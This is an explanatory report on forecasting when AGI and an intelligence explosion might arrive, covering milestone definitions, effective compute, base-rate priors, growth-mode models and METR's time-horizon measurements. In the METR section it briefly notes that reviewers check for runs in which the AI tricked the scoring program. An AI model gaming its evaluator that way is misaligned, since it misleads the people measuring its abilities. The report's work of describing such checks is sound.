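# When AGI and an intelligence explosion would arrive if AI progress continues or accelerates

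## What is being timed, and three ways progress could go

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most of the debate concerns two events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that many years of progress at the old pace happen in a year or less. Forecasters treat the two together because AI research is cognitive work, so an AI that can do it can help build its successor, which can then help more. To date either event, a forecaster has to decide what counts as reaching it and assume a rate of progress. Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from differences in those choices.

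### The milestones

People disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as "AGI", which makes its arrival awkward to time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly forecasts more precise milestones, and other forecasters now use its names for them. The tests in the right-hand column come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
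| Automated Coder (AC) | AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it codes as productively on its own as the human staff would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that a company would prefer, used alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | It passes the AC test and, on 1% of the computing power, directs research as well as a staff made up of copies of the company's best researcher |
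| AGI | AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost | None; the group uses the word loosely |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not all at once |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

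The coder and the researcher are specialists, so a SAR might be mediocre at law or medicine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that whoever has one will soon use it to build TED-AI or superintelligence. But in the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to ASI sometimes takes months, and sometimes the intelligence explosion stalls until more chips arrive.

The definitions of these terms also change. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required a SAR to match the best human researcher at 30 times the speed, in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The December 2025 definition dropped both multiples, so a SAR date from early 2025 and one from late 2026 refer to different systems. The meaning of "AGI" varies even more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it on its graphs to mean TED-AI, which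 is a higher bar than matching an ordinary human.

Two forecasters can therefore name different years even when they agree completely. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in April 2025 Eli Lifland gave even odds of a superhuman coder (somewhat stronger than an AC) by 2030 and of AGI by 2031. If a journalist asked one person with that view about the superhuman coder and another about AGI, their answers would differ by a year.

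In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. An occupation is made of tasks, so the difference in meaning is far too small to explain a 69-year gap. Many respondents probably had not thought hard about either question.

Unlike everything in the table, an intelligence explosion is a stretch of time, so dating it requires a rule for when it has begun. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formal rule for the special case of a *software* intelligence explosion, in which the company gets no new chips or staff. The rule requires that each further 1% rise in the level of AI technology, $A$, increase its growth rate, $g$, by at least some minimum percentage, however high $A$ climbs.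 This tests whether the process sustains itself, but doesn't measure how many years of progress at the old pace fit into one year. A one-off tenfold speed-up would therefore fail the test even though it packed ten years of progress into one, and a feedback loop that strengthened very slowly would pass long before anyone noticed a dramatic change.

### What progress is made of

AI improves because companies put more computing power and research labour into it. Training compute is the computing power used to make a model, and for the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas. Research labour is the people, and increasingly the AI agents, who think of the tests, write the code and interpret the results. Labour and experiment compute together yield better algorithms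 and better training data, which the field groups as "software". Tadepalli adds inference compute, which runs finished models and so limits how many AI researchers a company can have at work at once. The same chip can be used for training, experiments or inference, but only one at a time.

Better software lets a company reach the same ability with less training compute. The field's common measure that accounts for this saving is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, and the company also trains with five times as much compute, effective compute rises fiftyfold. The new model should then perform about as well as one trained the old way with fifty times the compute.

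The concept of effective compute is clearer than the evidence for how fast it grows. Epoch AI's best guess is that software alone contributes a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes yearly gains of fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from compute, or thirteenfold combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective compute from pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, at more than tenfold a year.

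Effective compute is also a simplification, because the efficiency gain depends on the scale of training. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions may therefore come from using a few old ones at larger scale, and that part would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Whether two models have "the same ability" also depends on how ability is measured. Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now display the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, in place of effective compute.

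### Steady, faster steady and rising

Forecasters often measure progress in years instead of these units. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research. They convert this to 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The natural unit for such estimates is what this report calls an old-pace year, which is the amount of progress made in a year at the historical pace, before AI contributed much to AI research.

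Let $x$ be the progress made so far, in old-pace years, and $v$ the pace, in old-pace years per calendar year. At a steady pace, $v$ stays at 1. At a faster steady pace, $v$ stays at a constant above 1, because a recent speed-up lasts but does not grow. At a rising pace, $v$ increases with $x$, because each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

Under "steady" progress, effective compute still multiplies by about the same factor every year, which takes growing effort because good ideas get harder to find. Progress could also slow down. In METR's note, compute growth slows after 2029, which would push progress below its historical pace unless help from AI made up the difference.

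Now take a milestone six old-pace years away. At a steady pace it arrives in six years. At a constant doubled pace it arrives in three. (Doubling is a realistic figure to try: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.) For the rising case, let the pace start at double and double again with every two old-pace years of progress made, so that $v = 2 \cdot 2^{x/2}$. A small step $dx$ then takes $dx/v$ calendar years, and adding up the steps gives

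$$T=\int_0^6 \frac{dx}{2\cdot 2^{x/2}}=\frac{1-2^{-3}}{\ln 2}\approx 1.26 \text{ years,}$$

or about 1.3 years. The first two old-pace years of progress take almost nine months, the next two a little over four, and the last two about two. By the end the pace is sixteen times the historical one, and the final twelve months contain about 5.4 old-pace years of progress. That is roughly what an intelligence explosion means, whereas the constant doubled pace never fits more than two old years into one.

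When the pace is rising, the distance to the milestone has little effect on the wait. If the milestone is twelve years away at the old pace instead of six, the wait grows by only two months, to 1.42 years, and it never exceeds 1.44 years however far away the milestone is. Real research has to hit limits somewhere, so nobody should trust the formula that far out. But it explains why people who expect a rising pace argue mostly about how strongly progress feeds on itself, while people who expect a steady pace argue about how much is left to do.

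Kokotajlo and Lifland made this kind of calculation for the step from a superhuman coder to their version of a SAR. They guessed that humans alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would most likely need about four years. They then assumed AI would speed up the work fivefold at the start and 25-fold at the end, allowed a 15% chance that the first such coder would already be a SAR, and got a median of 0.3 years. The arithmetic is sound, but they acknowledge that the four-year estimate and the two speedups rest heavily on judgement.

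One team may use more than one of the cases. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent faster pace, assuming it rises no further. They also separately ran their full model, in which automation keeps raising the pace.

### One year from a spread of years

Uncertain inputs give a spread of dates, and the spread is lopsided: a milestone still ahead cannot arrive before today, while delays can run for decades. Suppose a forecaster considers ten outcomes equally likely, with arrival in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, with half the outcomes on either side, is 2031. The mean, or average, is about 2040, because the two latest outcomes pull it out. If the last outcome is "never" instead of 2090, the mode and median stay where they were and the mean ceases to exist, since there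 is no date to average in. Anyone who gives even a small chance to "never" has no mean date, which is one reason forecasters quote medians. (The median goes too if "never" gets more than half.)

Real forecasts have this shape. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

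The best-known confusion over these terms concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander had already told readers at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped by a year during the writing, but that 2027 was still his most likely year and "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

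Many people took the title as a prediction anyway. When the group published its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. That output need not match either the mode or the median of the full distribution. The newspapers also mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. Forecasts had moved later, with Kokotajlo's AGI median going from 2028 to the end of 2030 by January 2026, but measuring the shift requires comparing medians with medians.

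### Dates that assume nobody slows down

A forecast may also be conditional. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but some of them had assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November update likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasts cited below make the same assumption unless the forecasters say otherwise. Forecasters still have to allow for shortages of chips, electricity or useful data, since these are not deliberate slowdowns.

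Assuming no slowdown can make a forecast date much earlier. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. Their median date is then before the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, but after it overall. It is also consistent to forecast a SAR in 2027 and campaign for a pause, as Lifland and colleagues did in November. If the pause came and no SAR arrived, their forecast would be untested.

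## Base rates: what history suggests before any trend is measured

A forecaster needs a starting probability before looking at what AI systems can do or how fast they improve. A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases, can supply one. Because AGI has never arrived, forecasters can instead use the number of years researchers have already spent trying to build it and the record of other ambitious projects. For an intelligence explosion, the closest precedent is the world economy, which has shifted to much faster growth at least twice.

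### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. The same method works for an event that has failed to happen every year so far. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, $p$, and start by considering every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A run of $n$ failures is likelier if $p$ is small, so afterwards each value of $p$ gets weight in proportion to $(1-p)^n$. The chance of success next year is the average of $p$ under those weights:

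$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession for a run of failures. It gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the fraction of successes.

AI researchers usually date their field to a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. That makes 70 failed years by the end of 2026, so the rule gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027. If it doesn't, the chance for 2028 is 1 in 73, and so on. The chance that the next ten years all fail is

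$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{71}{81},$$

which leaves about 12% for AGI by the end of 2036.

That moderate-sounding figure comes from an absurd starting point. In 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. If each trial is a month, the chance of AGI in the first ten years becomes 99%. The rule lowers its estimate only as failures accumulate, although anyone in 1956 could have known that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

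### Davidson's four inputs

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson keeps the trials but corrects the starting point. He asks what someone isolated since 1956 should believe about when AGI will arrive, if they know only how much research and computing power went into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived yet. He uses "AGI" in the same sense as this report.

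The answer depends on four inputs. The first-trial probability, $f$, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, $v$, controls how quickly failures change that initial belief. The start date determines which failures count, and the trial definition says what a single attempt is. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{v}{v/f+n}.$$

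One can read this as starting with $v/f$ imaginary trials, $v$ of them successful, and then adding the $n$ real failures from history. Laplace's rule is the special case $f=1/2$, $v=1$.

Davidson's preferred values are $f=1/300$ and $v=1$, with calendar years as trials. After 70 failures, the yearly chance is $1/(300+70)$, or 0.27%. The chance that the next ten trials all fail is 369/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 2.6%. That is roughly a fifth of Laplace's figure, and nearly all of the difference comes from $f$.

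To choose $f$, Davidson looked at four classes of past or possible events.

| Class | Evidence | First-trial probability it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
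| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two so far, with the yearly chance scaled to the speed of technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The yearly chance that an open one is resolved | About 1/170 |

The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson gives most weight to the ambitious technologies, while allowing for the failures that a list of successes leaves out. He estimates that $f$ is between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central guess of 1/300. With $v=1$, that guess implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of effort and a 50% chance within 299 years. Across the full range, the chance of AGI in the next ten years runs from 0.9% to 5.6%.

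The other choices matter less than one might expect. Suppose someone starts at $f=1/100$ and sees 100 failures. The yearly chance then falls to 1/1100 with $v=0.1$, 1/200 with $v=1$, and 1/110 with $v=10$. Davidson finds only values near 1 reasonable and prefers 0.5 to 1. Cutting $v$ to 0.5 lowers the ten-year figure from 2.6% to 2.2%.

The start date affects the estimate much less when years are weighted by how much technological progress they contained. If every year counts equally and people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, there have been thousands of years of failure, and the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 falls to about 0.2% whatever $f$ is. But a Bronze Age year contained far less technological progress than a recent one. When Davidson weights years by that progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and the chance falls from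 4.2% to 3.1%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. If a field's workforce grows at a constant rate, so does this total, and every year contains the same number of trials. US research grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson treats as typical. AI research grew by about 11% a year, so one year of it contains as many trials as about two and a half typical years.

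A trial can also be defined as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. To compare compute with research, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while cumulative AI research roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so in the central case Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a calendar year then contains over seven typical years' worth of trials.

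The table brings these calculations up to the end of 2026, with $f=1/300$ per typical year and $v=1$.

| Trial | Typical years' worth of failures so far | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year | 70 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1% more cumulative research | about 174 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | about 239 | 1.4% | 12% |

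Faster growth in inputs has two opposite effects. It adds to the failures already on record, which lowers the chance per trial, and it packs more trials into each coming year. Because $f$ is small, the failures take away less than the extra trials add. The gain lasts only while the inputs keep growing. If the number of AI researchers levelled off, each further year would raise the running total by a smaller percentage, and trials would become rarer. The compute row assumes fivefold growth from 2020 all the way to 2036, so it is the most fragile of the three. (That it matches Laplace's 12% is a coincidence.)

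Davidson's own calculation started from the end of 2020. The central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using compute. The compute estimate was higher partly because it gave half its weight to a much later start date. Davidson then combined the three, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and shifted weight towards the rules that had given AGI the lowest chance of arriving by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the median date is after 2100.

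Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, as is now the case, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That is probably too large a drop, because his cautious scenario assumed that training compute would grow only about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. At fivefold a year, that increase takes less than five years.

### Objections to the prior

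One objection to the model is that it makes 1957 the single most likely year for AGI, when nobody could have built it then. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic and tests a version in which AGI requires ten steps, completed in order. For a fair comparison, both versions give the same chance of success in the first 100 years. The ten-step version's estimate starts near zero, catches up after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of two of the original's. The two are close because neither uses any information on how many steps remain, so the last step could always be next. This answers the objection only for someone with no view on which steps remain. Anyone who has such a view should use it, because the model leaves that evidence out.

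A related complaint is that AGI requires several abilities to arrive, rather than a single event. Splitting AGI into independent parts, with the chance of reaching it in the first century again held fixed, raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% for two parts and 6.9% for a hundred, because probability moves from the early decades to the later ones. The estimate falls if someone claims to know that several parts are still unsolved. Applying Laplace's rule separately to three parts that had each gone unsolved for 64 years gives a 0.8% chance of finishing all of them by 2036, compared with 20% for one part.

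But this calculation depends heavily on the parts being independent. If AGI had a thousand parts and researchers had solved 997, those successes would not raise the estimated chance of solving the other three. Davidson calls the independence assumption aggressive, and it fits recent AI badly, since a single general-purpose model tends to improve at many tasks together.

The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower starting probability. He replies that those cases call for different inputs. People pursued them for far longer, no serious field is now trying to achieve most of them, and they may be impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons to leave out alchemy, but they don't determine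 whether $f$ should be 1/100 or 1/1000. Davidson admits that all four arguments for his range are fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

Even so, seventy years of failed attempts are weak evidence that AGI is far away. For someone who started with a chance of 1/1000 per year, they lower it only to 1/1070. A very low probability has to come from having thought, before anyone tried, that AGI would take many centuries. People who started out optimistic should revise their estimates more. Someone who started in 1956 with a 1 in 10 chance of AGI per year, and a 20% chance that it was impossible, should have raised the chance that it was impossible to 67% by 2020.

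### How much the prior counts once there is evidence

Davidson's person in isolation has never seen an AI system, but real forecasters have. Davidson says the framework stops being useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. A forecast of the number of transistors on a chip, for example, would use its past growth rather than a count of the years in which it had failed to reach some target.

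The choice of prior matters less as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose that what people know about current AI is 20 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. By Bayes' rule, that evidence raises the 2.6% prior to 35% and Laplace's 12% to 74%, which is still a large gap. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely, the results are 96% and 99%.

No one can read the true likelihood ratio off a chart, and people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about that ratio. In 2021 Davidson thought direct evidence should lower the near-term probability, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. The improvement since then has weakened that argument and may have reversed it. The prior is now of little use for predicting the date. It is mainly useful for showing how strong the evidence must be to support a forecast. A forecaster who starts from 2.6% and gives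 even odds of AGI by 2036 is implicitly claiming evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to 1.

### Earlier jumps in economic growth

Past growth spurts are an imperfect reference class for an intelligence explosion because they concern the output of the whole world, and AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies before the effect showed up in world output. Still, they are the only times human productive power has started growing much faster.

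The base rate for this depends on the unit, as it did for AGI. Two such changes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, have happened in about 12,000 years, or one per 6,000 years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates that world output grew from \$1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to \$73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is about 15.5 doublings, or one revolution for every eight doublings. The latest doubling took 19 years. At that speed, the chance of another revolution is about 1 in 150 per year, some forty times the rate based on years. Counting doublings makes more sense if larger economies produce more inventions, but two cases are very few to base either rate on.

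In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) found that three periods of exponential growth, with transitions of varying sharpness, fit 54 estimates of world product well. The estimates go back two million years, and most are built from population figures. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 909 years under farming, and the fit implies that it will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Growth under farming was thus about 250 times as fast as under hunting, and growth under industry would be about 140 times as fast as under farming. If growth in the next period is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

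The timing is much less certain. If each mode lasts until it has multiplied output by about as much as earlier modes did, the next transition falls in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode one copies and how one counts the growth. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, he got almost the same doubling time for the industrial mode, 6.4 years, but a changeover around 2060 instead of 2020.

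The obvious objection is that the pattern rests on only two transitions, or three if one follows Hanson in adding the growth of animal brains. The 6.3-year doubling time is also a projection. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and the model projected that this time would shorten. Instead, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

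Roodman's model has no separate modes. In the technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits world output since 10,000 BCE to an equation in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, $y$, plus random shocks. Without the shocks and a small correction for depreciation, it is

$$\frac{\dot y}{y}=s\,y^{B},\qquad B\approx 0.55.$$

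Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Doubling times that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. The median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. Recent growth has been slower than the curve implies, so starting from the actual 19-year doubling that ended in 2019 moves the date to around 2060, because the remaining doublings then add up to about 41 years.

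Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks the economy could shoot upwards, with AI the most plausible cause, or collapse. An earlier forecast gives reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has halved since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968.

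The slowdown is also the main objection to Roodman's model. When he predicted each data point by fitting the model to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while output at the four latest points, all since 1990, was low relative to the predictions. Growth in the nineteenth century looks more like the break Hanson describes than like smooth acceleration, and growth since 1990 seems to fit neither pattern.

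*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for why growth might have stopped accelerating. As ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires ever more people to look for them. For most of history, a richer world supported a larger population, which found more ideas, which made the world richer still. That loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. If AI can do the work of researchers, a richer world could run more AI researchers, and the loop could restart. So one can accept that growth has not sped up since 1880 and still expect it to do so after AGI. But that expectation rests on what AGI could do, and the historical curve adds little support for it.

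Critics reply that such models are fragile. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that growth in models of an AI economy depends on a single number, the returns to adding more capital. If it is slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, but if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. This is a fair criticism of deriving a date from such a model, but a weaker defence of steady growth, which also requires a precise balance. Roodman shows that steady growth almost never occurs once technology and every other input depend on output, and that standard models produce it only because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that people who trust neither kind of model should still give some probability to another speed-up, because growth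 has sped up greatly before.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked in recent data for signs of a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. His central question is how easily information and computers can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. An elasticity above 1 means that when computers get cheaper relative to workers, businesses buy so many more computers that total spending on computers rises. Capital's share of income therefore climbs towards 100%, and growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up.

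The model predicts the direction in which six economic statistics should move, and four of the predictions failed. For instance, productivity growth should have been rising but was falling. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus's tests imply that there will be no singularity before 2100.

The tests are good evidence that computers were not transforming the economy in the period they cover. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because a fast-growing sector hardly affects the economy's totals while it is small. Hanson's paper includes a simulated transition in which a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises that year's growth rate by 6%, say from 3% to 3.2%, and the previous year's by less than 0.4%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If a transition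 were nearly that abrupt, Nordhaus's statistics would look normal until about a year before it became obvious.

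## Extending the measured trend at a steady pace

An AI-driven boom would show up late in economic statistics, so most forecasters track AI systems instead. They pick a measure of ability that has grown steadily, decide what value would count as AGI, and calculate when the trend would reach it. The most popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

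### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, such as writing a function to a specification or training a classifier. The January 2026 version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and comes with a program that scores the answer.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they work as fast as they can. About four people usually try each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate. It did this for 29% of the tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*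 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Estimates are much more common for long tasks, where METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

Next, the AI attempts every task six times, with tools but no human help, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. METR then fits a curve to the results. If $p$ is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task of length $t$, the curve is

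$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the AI's ability, and $\beta$ reflects how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At $p=1/2$ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At $p=0.8$ the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$.

The curve is rather flat for recent models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours (METR's corrected figure is about 12) and an 80% horizon of one hour. Those numbers imply $\beta\approx0.36$, so doubling task length from 14 to 28 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 41%. A few lucky or unlucky results on the longest tasks can therefore change the 50% horizon a lot.

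The horizon measures how much human work a task contains, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is therefore not the length of time an AI can work on its own, a common reading that METR (2026) rejected in January. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance on every task.

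### How fast horizons have grown

The last row of the table comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others from METR's January estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
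| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (196 days), or grew 3.6-fold a year. Counting only models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 puts the doubling time at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, or nearly sevenfold growth a year. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time is 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, but this estimate rests on even fewer models.

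Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new set better but accepts that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

There were signs of faster growth before the change, though. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt concluded at the time that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

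A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data for 26 AIs, letting the difficulty of a task depend on its length in whatever way fitted best. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. An AI that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, while going from half an hour to five hours is a much bigger step, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 probably required little improvement in ability. Above half an hour, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of length, as a steady extrapolation requires. The data don't include tasks long enough to show whether that holds for tasks that take months.

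The human times are another weak point, because METR's calculation treats each one as exact. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), estimated how uncertainty in those times affects the results. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would have been faster than the chart shows. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

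### Why measurement is getting harder

A test can locate the 50% point only if it contains plenty of tasks the AI fails. By early 2026 METR had few of those left, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Before that result came out, Todd had used Mythos's other benchmark scores to estimate a horizon of around 40 hours, which is longer than any task in the test.

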